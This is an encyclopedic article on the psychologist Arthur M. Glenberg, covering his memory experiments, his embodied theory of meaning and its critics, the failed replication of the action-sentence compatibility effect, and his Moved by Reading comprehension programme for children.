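# Arthur M. Glenberg: career, theories of memory and language, and comments on large language models

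## Education, university posts and early memory experiments

Arthur M. Glenberg is an American cognitive psychologist, emeritus at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Arizona State University. He began with laboratory studies of how people memorise words and became known for arguing for embodied cognition, the view that thinking, memory and language depend on the body's systems for perception, action and emotion. He directed Arizona State's *Laboratory for Embodied Cognition*, whose motto is *Ago ergo cogito* ("I act, therefore I think").

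On the embodied view, how a creature thinks depends on the sort of body it has. In *From the Revolution to Embodiment*, a history of their field, Glenberg et al. (2013) recall that in 1988 most cognitive psychologists took the opposing view that thinking, in people as in computers, is the manipulation of abstract symbols by rules. On this account, the mental symbol for a bird had no more in common with a bird than the English word does, and the body made no difference to thought. Glenberg et al. admit that some would call this description a caricature.

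The same outlook includes the ideas of affordances and mental models. An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a creature with a particular body. A chair, for example, affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Glenberg took this idea from the perception psychologist James Gibson. A mental model is a reader's or listener's inner representation of the situation described, rather than of the words describing it. Someone who reads that the farmer drove the tractor into the barn and knows that the field is empty is using a mental model, since the sentence never mentions the field.

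### Career

Glenberg received an A.B. from Miami University in 1970 and a Ph.D. from the University of Michigan in 1974, according to Arizona State University. He came to memory research almost by accident. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychologist works in the mysterious realm of human memory*, he recalled that one of his Miami teachers saw him in the statistics lab two years after his first psychology course and greeted him by name. Glenberg was amazed that the teacher remembered it, then flattered to be offered a place in the teacher's laboratory, where the research was on techniques for improving memory. At Michigan, his doctoral supervisor was Arthur Melton, who had published a review of research on spaced repetition in 1970. Glenberg's own list of publications also begins with spaced repetition.

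Wisconsin hired him as an assistant professor in 1974 and promoted him to associate professor in 1980 and full professor in 1986. He was still there in April 2007, when *UW-Madison announces 2007 Distinguished Teaching Award winners* (Wolff, 2007) reported that he had won a Chancellor's Award for teaching. His committee posts at Arizona State date from 2008 and his first grant there from May of that year, so he moved between April 2007 and May 2008. He retired in about 2020, but Arizona State also lists him for a dissertation course in autumn 2022. The author note in Abbey's listing of *Learning from Data* describes him as emeritus at both universities.

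Glenberg's statistics textbook, *Learning from Data*, first came out in 1988 and reached a fourth edition in 2024. Matthew Andrzejewski co-authored the last two editions. Glenberg taught introductory statistics at Wisconsin for years, and he told Wolff that he had students criticise the statistics in news reports.

He has also held posts in Europe. A lecture notice from the Universidad de Salamanca, *Joint action ramps-up the mirror neuron system* (2016), lists him as *Investigador Distinguido* (distinguished researcher) at the university, and he belongs to INICO, a research institute there. From 2021 to 2023 he was a Mercator Fellow at Tübingen, in a research unit whose subject was close to his own. The University of Tübingen's *Modal and amodal cognition* describes the unit's question as whether the mind represents the world in formats tied to the senses and movement (modal), in abstract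 formats (amodal), or in both, and how the two interact.

He is a fellow of the Association for Psychological Science and of the Society of Experimental Psychologists. *Prof. Dr. Arthur Glenberg*, a profile from the Berlin research cluster Matters of Activity, credits him with over 100 peer-reviewed articles and, as of 2019, more than 20,000 citations. The most recent of his main honours is the Society for Text and Discourse's Distinguished Scientific Contribution Award, given for work on language, with an address at the society's July conference in Padua (*Award Announcements for 2025!*, 2025). An honour from this society would have been hard to predict from his first five years of publications, 1976 to 1980.

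### Spaced repetition

In Glenberg's early experiments, people saw lists of unrelated words and, after a delay, recalled as many as they could. A standard puzzle in this kind of research was the spacing effect, in which people usually remember a repeated item better when some time passes between its two presentations than when the second immediately follows the first. Most experiments used gaps of between a second and a few minutes, but Glenberg and Lehmann (1980) extended the gap to seven days in *Spacing repetitions over 1 week*.

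In one experiment, Wisconsin students worked through a deck of punched cards, each showing a pair of short, common nouns with no obvious connection, such as *goat* and *lamp*. They had ten seconds to think of a link between the words (the goat knocks over the lamp) and rate from 1 to 5 how hard it was to find. They turned the card when a recorded voice read out the next number. The experimenters deliberately didn't mention a memory test, because students who expected one might rehearse the words at home. The experiment used two such decks, and 16 of the pairs (32 words) appeared in both.

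Glenberg and Lehmann then varied two delays. The second deck came either a few minutes after the first or a week after it, and the surprise test came either about two minutes after the second deck or a week after it. At the test students had up to 15 minutes to write down every pair or single word they could remember. With 12 students in each of the four groups, these were the shares of the repeated words that they recalled:

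| | Test after about 2 minutes | Test after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Decks a few minutes apart | 42% | 6% |
| Decks a week apart | 24% | 14% |

On the immediate test, spacing reduced recall. Students who had seen both decks in one sitting remembered about 13 of the 32 words, against about 8 for those with a week in between. On the delayed test, spacing more than doubled recall, though only from about two words to between four and five. Glenberg and Lehmann call this pattern the proportionality rule. Wide gaps between repetitions hurt recall when the wait before the test is short relative to the gap, and help when the wait is long. Other psychologists first reported the pattern in 1962. Glenberg reproduced and extended it in 1976 with word pairs, then found it in free recall in 1977 with gaps of up to a minute and in 1979 with gaps of up to 26 minutes. He and Lehmann call it "somewhat amazing"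 that a rule that held over seconds also held over a week.

Glenberg's explanation, published in 1979, was the component-levels theory. When people take in a word, they also store some of its context, including their surroundings, their mood and what they were just thinking about. Context changes gradually over time, so a person who sees a word twice in quick succession stores much the same context twice, but stores more varied information if the presentations are far apart. At the test, if there are no better cues, recall depends on how well the current context matches what the person stored. This accounts for both columns of the table. Two minutes after the second deck, a student who saw both decks in one sitting has two records that fit the current context, while a student who saw the first deck a week earlier has only one. After another week, neither record fits well, and having stored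 two different contexts helps because part of one is more likely to match.

Some psychologists held that spacing simply produces a better stored memory, so the benefit should survive any delay. Component-levels theory implies that when the repetitions fall within a single list, a minute or two apart, the benefit should fade as the delay before the test grows, because after a week the whole session is equally remote. In the first experiment the benefit did vanish after a week, but by then students remembered so few of these words, mostly well under 10%, that a difference could hardly have shown. Glenberg and Lehmann ran two more experiments, using single words to raise the level of recall. The benefit was gone after a day when students had studied the words in a way that did not link them to one another, but it lasted two weeks when they had formed such links. These results fit the theory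 if the links act as cues of their own and make context less important.

Later research has supported the pattern in the table more than the explanation. Pyc, Balota and colleagues (2014), in *Between-list lag effects in recall depend on retention interval*, ran seven experiments with 536 participants and again found that the effect of spacing between lists depends on the delay before the test. Delaney, Verkoeijen and Spirgel (2010), in a long review of the spacing literature, had already discussed the joint effect of the two delays under the name "the Glenberg surface". But they did so in a section on the failure of existing spacing theories, where they also concluded that deliberately varying the context of individual items does not help.

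### Changing rooms

Smith, Glenberg and Bjork (1978) wrote in *Environmental context and human memory* that the term "context" had become "a kind of conceptual garbage can". They narrowed it to things an experimenter can deliberately change, such as the room, the time of day and the appearance of the person in charge.

In their best-known experiment, 16 Michigan undergraduates studied the same 40 nouns in two sessions three hours apart. Half studied in the same room both times, while the other half switched between a cluttered, windowless room in an old building off the main campus, where the experimenter wore a coat and tie, and a tiny compartment in a modern building, where he wore a flannel shirt and jeans. Three hours later, everyone took a surprise test in a third room. Those who had studied in two rooms recalled an average of 24.4 words, compared with 15.9 for those who had studied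 in one.

This very large difference came from a very small experiment. It is also hard to attribute to the rooms alone, because students saw the words on slides in one room and heard them on tape in the other, so the group that changed rooms both saw and heard them. Smith and colleagues reasonably count the mode of presentation as part of the environment, but this means they tested something slightly different from studying in two rooms. Imundo et al. (2020), in *Where and How to Learn*, report that the result has nevertheless been cited over 800 times, and contrast it with the popular advice to study in the same place every day.

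A later experiment in the same paper tested whether it helps to take a test in the room where one studied. The 112 participants, this time at Wisconsin, learned a long list of words and returned the next day to either the same room or a very different one. One room was bare, with electronic equipment lying about. The other was in the basement and had plants, posters, a bright drapery over the ceiling and a smell of perfume. On a free recall test, people in the same room recalled 13.6 words and people in the other room 9.1. On a recognition test, where they only had to say whether they had seen a word before, the room made no difference. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if the room helps people find a memory, the effect should appear mainly in recall, because a recognition test shows them the word.

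Seven years later, *Changing environmental context does not reliably affect memory* (Fernández Ramos and Glenberg, 1985) reported eight experiments on whether people remember more when tested in the room where they learned the material. The first showed no advantage for the same room. The next six tested whether features of the design had hidden the advantage, but none produced it reliably. The eighth copied the method of a published success, with more than twice as many subjects, and also showed no advantage. The results cast doubt on earlier successes, including Glenberg's own paper with Smith and Bjork. The last four experiments in that paper came from Steven Smith's master's thesis at Wisconsin.

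The 1985 paper is about whether returning to the same room for the test improves memory. It does not address the claim that studying in two rooms beats studying in one, which people who cite the two papers as flat contradictions tend to miss. A 2001 meta-analysis by Smith and Vela found an average same-room effect of 0.28 standard deviations, which falls between the two papers' results. The effect is real but modest, and experiments with a few dozen people would often miss it. These findings do not refute the component-levels theory, in which context includes much more than the physical room. They do make the theory harder to test, because the part of context that an experimenter can most easily control has a rather small effect.

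### From lists to texts

Meanwhile, Glenberg had started to study reading with William Epstein, a Wisconsin colleague. They investigated what the title of a 1982 paper by Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein called the illusion of knowing, in which readers believe they have understood a text when they have not. The researchers gave people short texts, some with sentences that contradicted each other, and told them to look for contradictions. Many readers missed them and still rated their understanding as high.

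This finding is awkward because checking was the readers' task. In a series of papers up to 1987, Glenberg and Epstein then studied what they called calibration of comprehension, meaning how closely people's confidence that they have understood a text matches their performance when tested on it. In their 1985 experiments, readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they could judge what followed from a text.

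A reader can take in every word of two sentences without noticing that they contradict each other. Such a reader lacks a mental model, meaning a working idea of the situation the sentences describe. This kind of failure can't occur in a list experiment, because participants only have to remember words such as *goat* and there is nothing further to understand.

In a 1987 paper, Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem looked for direct signs of mental models. In one of their stories, a man training for a marathon goes jogging. Half the readers learned that he put on his sweatshirt before setting off, and the other half that he took it off. The story continued without mentioning the sweatshirt again. At some point readers saw the word *sweatshirt* and had to say, as fast as they could, whether it had occurred in the story. Once the story had moved on a little, they were faster if the runner was wearing it.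 The two versions differed by little more than a verb, and the word was equally far back in both, but only in one did the sweatshirt go with the runner.

The result may have another explanation. A garment that someone puts on may simply be more prominent in the story than one he takes off, in which case readers need not have pictured a man running in a sweatshirt. The "minimalists", with whom Glenberg was still arguing in 1992 and 1993, also held that readers ordinarily infer very little beyond what a text makes easily available. But if the interpretation is right, it is a problem for older memory research, including Glenberg's own. His component-levels theory concerns how well the moment of testing matches the moment of study, and it does not obviously explain why it should matter whether a fictional runner has his sweatshirt on.

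Glenberg changed subject gradually. He kept publishing on rhythm, on the last items of lists and on the difference between words heard and words read until 1991, but by then he had also reviewed a book on mental models. In 1992 he and William Langston published experiments on how pictures help readers build such models. He had also come to think that understanding has more to do with imagination than with grammar. He told Wolff in 2007 that people follow a text by drawing on memories of their own dealings with objects and other people, as though imagining the situation, though not necessarily consciously. On that account, readers use memory to understand, and how many words they can repeat afterwards is secondary. In a 1997 paper, "What memory is for", Glenberg argued that memory is for action.

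## The 1997 theory that memory serves action, and its tests

Glenberg begins *What memory is for* (1997) by objecting that most theories of memory assume that memory is for memorising. He argues that psychologists test these theories with random lists of words for historical reasons and convenience, rather than because anyone has worked out what memory evolved to do. After decades of this work, they still disagreed about what happens when a person meets the same item twice. Some thought that repetition strengthens a single record, some that each occasion leaves its own record, and some that memory resembles a hologram. Glenberg also now rejected the idea that memory keeps events in order of time, and gave as one example a theory he had co-written in 1986.

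The paper came out in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long article together with short commentaries from other researchers and a reply from the author. Glenberg's article drew 25 commentaries. Many commentators welcomed the general idea but listed things it could not explain.

### The dictionary problem

Most memory theories of the time used abstract symbols, such as strings of zeros and ones. This raises the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols defined only by other symbols can mean anything. Glenberg compares the problem to learning a foreign word from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where every definition leads to more words the learner does not know. A system of such symbols can still reason correctly, for example by deriving that *a* is larger than *c* when *a* is larger than *b* and *b* is larger than *c*, but nothing in the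 system determines what *a*, *b* and *c* stand for.

The usual answer was that perception links symbols to things. The symbol for a horse, perhaps X19, means horses because the perceptual system attaches it to them. Glenberg had two main replies. Following the linguist George Lakoff, he argued that this would require sharply defined categories, so that X19 applied to every horse and no zebra, and that most human categories are fuzzy. He also cited the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed that one can attach the symbols of a formal language to quite different things without changing which sentences are true. The argument from fuzziness seems weaker than Putnam's, since a symbol could presumably attach to things by degrees.

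Aaron Benjamin and Robert Bjork (Glenberg's co-author on the changing-rooms paper) thought grounding was less of a problem than it seemed. They argued that strings of zeros and ones do crudely resemble the world, because similar events get similar strings, and that neurons are as arbitrary as symbols, yet brains solve the problem. They concluded that psychologists could leave grounding to engineers. In his reply, Glenberg objected that a fixed list of features is too rigid. For a baby, a table is first a place to be fed, then something to pull up on, then something to bang on and later to draw on, and no list made at the start would cover all of these uses. He did not address the point about neurons.

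### Meaning as possible action

Glenberg proposes instead that the meaning of an object, event or sentence for a particular person is what that person can do with it. For example, the distance and weight of the cup on his desk and the angle of its handle determine how he would reach for it, grip it and lift it, and that is a large part of what the cup means to him. Nobody has to attach this kind of representation to the world afterwards, because it came from dealing with the world. The idea is close to Gibson's affordances, except that Gibson did not want memory to add anything to what a person perceives.

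For Glenberg, the main purpose of memory is to add to what people perceive. A person lost in a wood can see soil, twigs and rocks, and whether the stones in a stream are close enough together to step across, but recognizing the path home takes experience. Memory combines that experience with what is visible, so that a path becomes the path home and a cup becomes one's own cup. What is visible has to take priority over what is remembered, or people would hallucinate.

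Glenberg's evidence included a study by Rieser and colleagues in which children and adults at home imagined their classroom and pointed to objects in it from a new position. When they actually changed position at home, five-year-olds pointed correctly every time. When they only imagined the change, five-year-olds were right on 2% of trials and nine-year-olds on 27%. Adults were still always right, but they usually took more than two seconds, which they never did when they actually moved. This shows that moving the body helps with spatial thinking, which is a smaller claim than that all meaning consists of possible actions.

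In the paper, Glenberg answers two objections to the larger claim. The first is that if meaning depends on the body, people with different bodies should understand the world differently. He accepts this prediction. For example, a low, narrow platform may be a chair for a child but not for her grandfather. But he thinks human bodies are similar enough for most meanings to be shared. The second objection is that a beautiful sunset means something although nobody can do anything with it. He answers that a sunset is a context, which combines with objects and memories to suggest actions that go with "warmth, relaxation, and a good beer".

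Carol Slater, a psychologist at Alma College, replied that the first snowfall of the season may suggest the same things as a sunset, yet people don't confuse the two. Glenberg responded that meaning depends on which actions are available in a particular situation and is not a set of movements. This explanation works much better for a glass, which a diner can drink from or tap for attention, than for a sunset, where the actions seem incidental to what people find meaningful.

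Abstract ideas pose a similar difficulty. Glenberg suggests that people understand them through concrete ones, so that "John cannot leave the house" calls up something like a push against a stronger force. When commentators brought up large numbers, he replied that people do arithmetic by learning to swap one set of written numerals for another by brute force, a procedure that is close to meaningless for them. He thus conceded that people can manipulate symbols by arbitrary rules, and denied only that most thinking works that way.

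### Mesh in place of association

Glenberg uses the word *mesh* for combining several patterns of possible action into one that a real body could carry out. He models this on speech, where a speaker who says *dog* already shapes the mouth for the vowel while making the *d*, because the tongue can be in only one place at a time. Glenberg thinks ideas combine in the same way. If someone imagines a ball with yellow and white stripes and then imagines letting the air out, the stripes crumple along with the ball, with no need for a separate rule about stripes.

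Glenberg wanted mesh to replace association, one of the oldest ideas in psychology. He argued that calling B an associate of A means little more than that B is more likely given A, which does not explain why some things are easier to connect than others. Rats connect illness with a new taste more easily than with a new sight, and pigeons do the opposite. People can easily imagine a Coke bottle as a vase or a weapon, but not as a chair. Colin MacLeod of the University of Toronto asked how a mesh was not just another association. Glenberg answered that associative theories have to bring in such limits from outside, while they are part of mesh because only some actions fit together. This is an advantage, but he gave no way to predict how well two ideas will mesh, so in practice one says that "Coke bottle" and "chair" do not mesh only after noticing that they go badly together.

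Glenberg also used mesh to reinterpret his experiment with the jogger's sweatshirt. Langston, Glenberg and a colleague tested whether the sweatshirt stays in mind because readers build a kind of map in which it is near the runner. Their texts described the positions of four objects, with the last either close to the first or farther away. Readers remembered the layout well, but the first object came to mind no more readily when the last was next to it. Glenberg concluded that distance has no effect of its own and that the sweatshirt stays in mind because it goes wherever the jogger goes.

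### Suppressing the surroundings

Memory usually works automatically. People walking home do not consciously recall which way to turn, and what they see around them largely controls their thinking. To plan a route several steps ahead, or to remember last week's walk, they have to think about something that is not in front of them. Glenberg proposes that people learn to suppress the influence of their surroundings so that past experience can guide their thinking instead. Doing so is dangerous, because someone who ignores their surroundings might walk into a river, and he suggests that the feeling of effort serves as a warning. Language requires the same skill, because people often have to think about things unrelated to their surroundings, as when they listen to a lecture.

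The proposal could explain why people look at the ceiling or shut their eyes when they try to remember something. In experiments that Glenberg and his colleagues published in full in 1998, people averted their gaze during moderately difficult memory tasks but not during easy ones. Looking away also made their answers more accurate. The second result matters more, because embarrassment might make people look away from a questioner but would not improve their memory. Still, any theory in which sights compete for attention would predict the same results, so the experiments support the claim that surroundings interfere with recollection but do not show that memory consists of patterns of action.

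David Schwartz and two colleagues at the University of Michigan pointed out that daydreamers ignore their surroundings without effort, while people at a boring lecture struggle to pay attention to theirs. This is the opposite of what we would expect if effort warned people that they were neglecting the world. Glenberg conceded that suppression comes in degrees and that effort has other sources, but maintained that daydreaming takes some effort. These changes make the idea more plausible, but they also make the feeling of effort weak evidence of whether someone is suppressing anything.

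Koriat and Goldsmith (1997), in *The myriad functions and metaphors of memory*, objected to the theory's scope. They counted 23 phenomena that Glenberg had tried to explain, and thought his ideas suited only some of them, mainly the unnoticed use of past experience in everyday action. They said his account of deliberate recollection added little to existing ones. For eyewitness testimony, for example, they preferred to ask how faithfully memory corresponds to past events. They considered the proposal a useful metaphor but, in terms of testable theories, "mainly a promissory note". Glenberg replied that a good account of memory ought to have consequences for language, planning and child development, and that evidence from several fields would lead to the right answer faster. But he agreed that he had "at best a framework", whose value would depend on the testable hypotheses it produced.

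Robert Logie of the University of Aberdeen defended working memory, the system that many psychologists believe holds a little information for a few seconds. Glenberg had denied that a separate system of this kind exists. Logie observed that if he shuts his eyes and reaches for a pen on his desk, something must keep track of where the pen is. He also described patients with brain damage who cannot remember a short list of words but converse normally and find their way around.

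In his reply, Glenberg cited a study that Logie had helped to write. Of 251 healthy people, 108 failed to show at least one of the effects that researchers treat as standard signs of working memory, and the results depended strongly on people's strategies. Glenberg therefore suggested that people have a set of skills for using memory, which psychologists mistake for a separate store. He compared their tests to a study of tennis in which the player stands in a special room with a table-tennis bat and tries not to be hit by squash balls and medicine balls. The results might be consistent and still reveal little about tennis. The comparison is a good warning about artificial tasks, but his argument is less convincing about the patients. He thought they might have lost the ability to use some strategy, but he didn't say which.

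Gail Musen of Barnard College made what may be the most damaging criticism. Psychologists had argued for about a decade over the format of mental images without settling it, because a theory that assumes one format can always be made to match the predictions of a theory that assumes another by changing the process that works on the images. She thought the same was true of embodied representations. Glenberg admitted that most of his assumptions about them were not currently testable, but replied that experiments with word lists also rest on untested assumptions and that it is better to state them. That is reasonable, but the theory still needed more specific predictions before an experiment could count against it.

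### The Indexical Hypothesis

Glenberg had also said he did not intend to address how arbitrary words attach to embodied representations, which he called "a deep problem." In 1999 he and David Robertson proposed the Indexical Hypothesis, a three-step account of how people understand a sentence. The sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" illustrates the steps.

1. The reader links the words to things: *Jareb* to a person, *the chair* to a chair and *the light bulb* to a bulb. If none of these is present, remembered or imagined ones will do.
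2. The reader derives what these things afford. A chair affords sitting, but it also affords standing on if it is sturdy enough. A bulb affords unscrewing, provided that a hand can reach it.
3. The reader meshes these possible actions as the syntax directs. Jareb is the one who stands, and the word *to* makes standing the means and changing the bulb the end. Standing on a chair brings him within reach of a ceiling light, so the actions fit together and the sentence makes sense.

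Suppose Jareb stands on a newspaper instead. The grammar is the same, and he can still stand on it and change a bulb, but standing on it no longer helps him reach the bulb. A reader notices this without having learned any fact about newspapers and light bulbs. Glenberg later used cases like this against computer models that learn from words alone.

The hypothesis fills only part of the gap he had left. It makes linking words to things a definite step, but does not explain how a child comes to make the links. It does suggest something to test. If readers understand a sentence by working out bodily actions, understanding it might interfere with their own actions.

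### The action-sentence compatibility effect

Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported such an effect in 2002. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, describe the usual procedure. People judge whether sentences make sense. Some sentences describe movement toward them ("Art handed you the pen") and others movement away ("You handed the pen to Art"). To answer yes, they release a key in the middle of a keyboard and press another, either nearer to their body or farther away. In the action-sentence compatibility effect, or ACE, people respond faster when their hand moves in the direction the sentence describes.

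In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. In another experiment in the same paper, it was 170 milliseconds. Both effects are large for this kind of research. The explanation was that understanding a sentence about receiving a pen sets off an internal simulation of the movement, which makes a real movement in the same direction easier to start. Other laboratories reported similar effects, and researchers often cited the ACE as evidence for embodied accounts of language.

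Megan Papesh published nine experiments, eight of which failed to find the effect, and some researchers had failed to find it in unpublished work. Morey and colleagues therefore organised a replication in 18 laboratories. They registered their methods and analysis in advance and decided to treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. Glenberg and Kaschak were among the authors.

The laboratories tested 1,492 people and analysed the results of 1,278, about 900 of them native English speakers. Participants heard 80 sentences, half of them nonsense, and a coloured square on the screen told them which key to press if a sentence made sense. These are the native speakers' average times from the start of the sentence until they released the middle key:

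| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement toward | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The average time was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched. The statistical analysis put the effect within about half a percent of zero. The non-native speakers showed no effect either, although their results are less certain because the researchers had to discard many sentences that these speakers often misjudged. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable ACE.

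People did respond slightly faster to sentences about movement toward them, whichever way they had to move their hand. Glenberg and several Spanish colleagues had found a similar difference in 2020 and suggested that things approaching the body are especially important to people. They may be right, but the ACE is a different effect, in which people respond faster when their hand moves in the direction the sentence describes.

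The laboratories used a later version of the task, from 2006, which is one possible defence of the original finding. They chose it partly because it seemed easier to run in many places, and they had no strong reason to expect a weaker effect from it. Papesh also found no sign of an effect in the last two experiments, which closely followed the 2002 method. The original first experiment had only 35 participants, so chance is a more likely explanation than some lost detail of the procedure.

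Morey and colleagues concluded that their result weakens the published case for embodied cognition, but not critically. It reduces confidence in experiments that resemble the ACE. They noted that it has no clear implications for other kinds of evidence, such as recordings of activity in the brain's motor areas while people process language. This is fair, but activity in a motor area does not show that understanding depends on it.

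Within Glenberg's theory, the failure matters most for the Indexical Hypothesis and for how literally one takes mesh. If people understand "Art handed you the pen" by preparing something like a real reach, that preparation should affect a reach they make at that moment, and in this task it does not. They might instead use what they know about pens and hands without preparing any movement. Glenberg had allowed for this in 1997. When Manuel de Vega of the Universidad de La Laguna objected that one can understand "Mary flew from Madrid to New York" without mentally going through the flight, Glenberg replied that no particular action is always part of understanding, and that people fill in as much as the context requires. That reply makes the missing ACE easier to accept, but it also strengthens Musen's criticism, because it becomes hard to name a sentence that must produce a motor effect if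 the theory is true.

Much of the 1997 paper does not depend on the ACE. The dictionary argument concerns what symbols need to have meaning, so response times cannot refute it. The findings on gaze aversion and on pointing around an imagined classroom rest on separate experiments. Glenberg went on to test in classrooms whether children understand a story better when they act it out with toys, and a failure to detect hidden movements in adults does not settle that question.

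## Moved by Reading, a method of teaching reading comprehension

Some children can pronounce every word of a sentence without understanding it. Glenberg (2011), in *How reading comprehension is embodied and why that matters*, calls this word-calling and traces it to a difference between learning to talk and learning to read. A baby hears "here is your bottle" and gets the bottle, so she can connect the word with the object. A child who sounds out *dog* rarely has a dog in front of her, and her halting pronunciation may not sound enough like the spoken word to bring one to mind. The book may have a picture, but nobody makes sure that she connects it with the word.

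Glenberg's programme, Moved by Reading, has children act out sentences with toys and then imagine doing so. The idea comes from the Indexical Hypothesis. A child who moves the right toy to the right place must have linked the words to things and followed the syntax. Glenberg doubted the usual remedies for poor comprehension. He thought that drilling children in fluent reading before they get much meaning out of it "sounds like torture", and that telling them to picture what they read assumes they already understand the words.

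### A lesson with the toy farm

In the original version, called physical manipulation, a child sits in front of a toy farm while the experimenter names the barn, the animals and the other pieces and has her move each one. She then reads aloud a short story about Ben, who is giving his animals breakfast. Five of the sentences end with a drawing of a green traffic light, her signal to act out what she has just read. After "He pushes the hay down the hole", she makes the toy farmer push a toy bale through a hole in the hayloft, and it drops into the goat's pen.

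In the second stage, imagined manipulation, the child doesn't touch the toys. She reads "The goat chased the horse into the corral", puts a finger on the green light and imagines how she would move the goat out of its pen and over to the horse. During practice the experimenter asks her to describe what she imagined, including steps the sentence leaves out. Glenberg thinks this works better than asking her to form mental pictures, because she has just done what she is asked to imagine.

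Children in the control group read the same stories with the same toys in view but don't touch them. When they reach a green light, they read the sentence again, at first aloud and later silently. For both groups, the experimenter then covers the toys, chats with the child for two minutes and gives a test. Some questions are about what happened in the story. Others, such as whether Ben and the goat are on the same floor at the beginning, require an inference. The answer isn't in the story, but a child who has pictured Ben in the hayloft can work it out.

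### The experiments of 2004

Glenberg, Kaschak and colleagues filed the patent application *Method for enhancing reading comprehension* (2004) in June 2003. It describes three experiments in Madison schools, which they also published in a journal in 2004. The application claims the method of acting out sentences, the later step of imagining, and a kit of texts and toys. One of the five inventors, Joel Levin, had studied how activity affects children's mental imagery since the early 1970s.

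The first experiment had 32 second-graders, the second 28 first-graders, and the third 25 children from both grades. The table shows the share of green-light sentences whose main idea the children recalled, first while using the method and then with a set of toys they had not trained on. In the first two experiments, the children no longer acted anything out when they got the new toys.

| | Trained children, using the method | Comparison children | Trained children, new toys | Comparison children, new toys |
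|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: acting out | 76% | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: acting out | 63% | 38% | 29% | 39% |
| Experiment 3: imagining | 66% | 27% | 72% | 47% |

Acting out the sentences helped the children a great deal while they were doing it. The second experiment is better evidence of this because its comparison children reread the sentences, while those in the first experiment read them only once. But the benefit disappeared as soon as the children stopped acting out the sentences. In one session of the first experiment, with the toys out of sight, the trained children recalled less than the comparison children (46% against 64%), and the inventors had no reasonable explanation for this.

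The third experiment added imagined manipulation to solve this problem, and the advantage in recall carried over to new toys. This is encouraging, but the comparison group had only seven children, who recalled unusually little even on their first story. The green lights were still in the text, and the experimenters reminded half the children what the lights meant. The trained children had no reliable advantage on the yes-or-no inference questions about the new stories. Glenberg's 2011 overview reports the third experiment but omits the two in which the training did not transfer.

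### From toys to screens

The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, paid for much of the early work. Its *Training Indexing To Enhance Meaning Extraction In Young Readers* records a grant of $751,190 to Glenberg at Wisconsin from August 2003 to July 2007. The plans included having teachers use imagined manipulation in class for half a year and following the children for another half-year. In 2011, however, the longest delay after which Glenberg could report a benefit was about three weeks, and he admitted that the long-term data were "not as secure as one would like".

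He and his colleagues also had to show that the method could work without one adult per child. In a 2007 study, groups of three children who took turns reading and moving the toys scored 1.72 standard deviations higher on comprehension questions than groups who reread. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Glenberg then worked with Andrew Goldberg and Xiaojin Zhu at Wisconsin on a computer version in which children drag pictures around a screen. Sparks (2011) reports in *Studies Find Students Learn More by ‘Acting Out’ Text* that they tested it with 53 first- and second-graders in Madison. Its advantage over rereading was 1.16 standard deviations, about the same as with real toys.

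By then Glenberg was at Arizona State. In *Improving Reading to Improve Math*, Glenberg, Willford and colleagues (2011) tried the method on mathematical story problems. In one, Ray is number 4 of 7 contestants in a talent show. There are 2 objects on the stage, and he uses telekinesis to lift a 22-pound computer and a 55-pound dumbbell. The child has to work out how many pounds he has lifted. A child who adds every number without following the story gets 90 instead of 77.

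The study had 97 third- and fourth-graders from seven classes. On the first day, the trained children moved pictures on their laptops. On the second, they moved the pictures for half the stories and imagined moving them for the rest. On the third, they only imagined moving them. Children in the control classes used irrelevant numbers in about 59% of their solutions. Training lowered that share by about 20 percentage points, which Glenberg and colleagues describe as a 35% reduction. It also raised the share of correct answers, though on the third day alone this gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

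The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual children, and they deliberately put two classes made up mostly of English learners in the trained group, which should have worked against the method. But the control children did not reread anything and were only told that a green dot marked an important sentence, so the trained children may simply have spent longer on the text. Glenberg and colleagues reply that earlier studies had controlled for time, and that imagining involves no movement. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weak because imagining also takes time.

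Sparks reported in 2011 that Glenberg's team was discussing a large-scale trial with the publisher Macmillan/McGraw-Hill, but the main later trials of Moved by Reading and its iPad version each had fewer than a hundred children.

### Bilingual children and EMBRACE

In Arizona, Glenberg began working with Spanish-speaking children who were learning to read in English. Adelaida Restrepo, who studies language development, and the computer scientist Erin Walker became his main collaborators. In 2018, *Moved by Reading in a Spanish-Speaking, Dual Language Learner Population* reported a trial that randomly assigned 61 such children to one of four groups, which were an English-only version, a version with Spanish support, and a control group for each. Children using the Spanish-support version did better than both control groups when they moved objects, and those using the English-only version did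 so when they imagined moving them. With about 15 children in each group, it is hard to know whether this difference means anything. Neither version led to significant improvement on a new, unrelated text.

Walker designed the iPad version, EMBRACE (Enhanced Moved by Reading to Accelerate Comprehension in English), according to the University of Pittsburgh's *A Reading Comprehension Intervention for Dual Language Learners* (2022). The National Science Foundation supported its development. Children read a story of several chapters and drag pictures to match the sentences in blue. If a child moves the wrong picture, the iPad makes a noise and the picture snaps back. In the Spanish-support version, children can also tap a difficult word to hear it in English and Spanish.

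In *When (and how) interacting with technology-enhanced storybooks helps dual language learners*, Walker, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 93 children to four versions of the app. On a farm story, children who moved the pictures scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on inference questions than those who only read. Moving the pictures had no overall benefit on a harder text about the circulatory system, although good decoders (children who could turn print into words easily) remembered more of its details. The researchers overstate these results in their public significance statement, where they claim a significant improvement on both kinds of text. They also excluded weak decoders, children with little Spanish and those who missed more than a quarter of the sessions, which left 70 children for the farm story and 63 for the circulatory system text.

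In *A Reading Comprehension Intervention for Dual Language Learners With Weak Language and Reading Skills* (2022), Sanabria, Restrepo, Walker and Glenberg reported a later randomised trial with 56 children in second to fifth grade who had more serious difficulties. All had trouble understanding written English, and half had a developmental language disorder. The researchers tested the children on the stories in the app, on two further texts without instruction, and on a standard reading test. Overall, the programme had no statistically significant effect.

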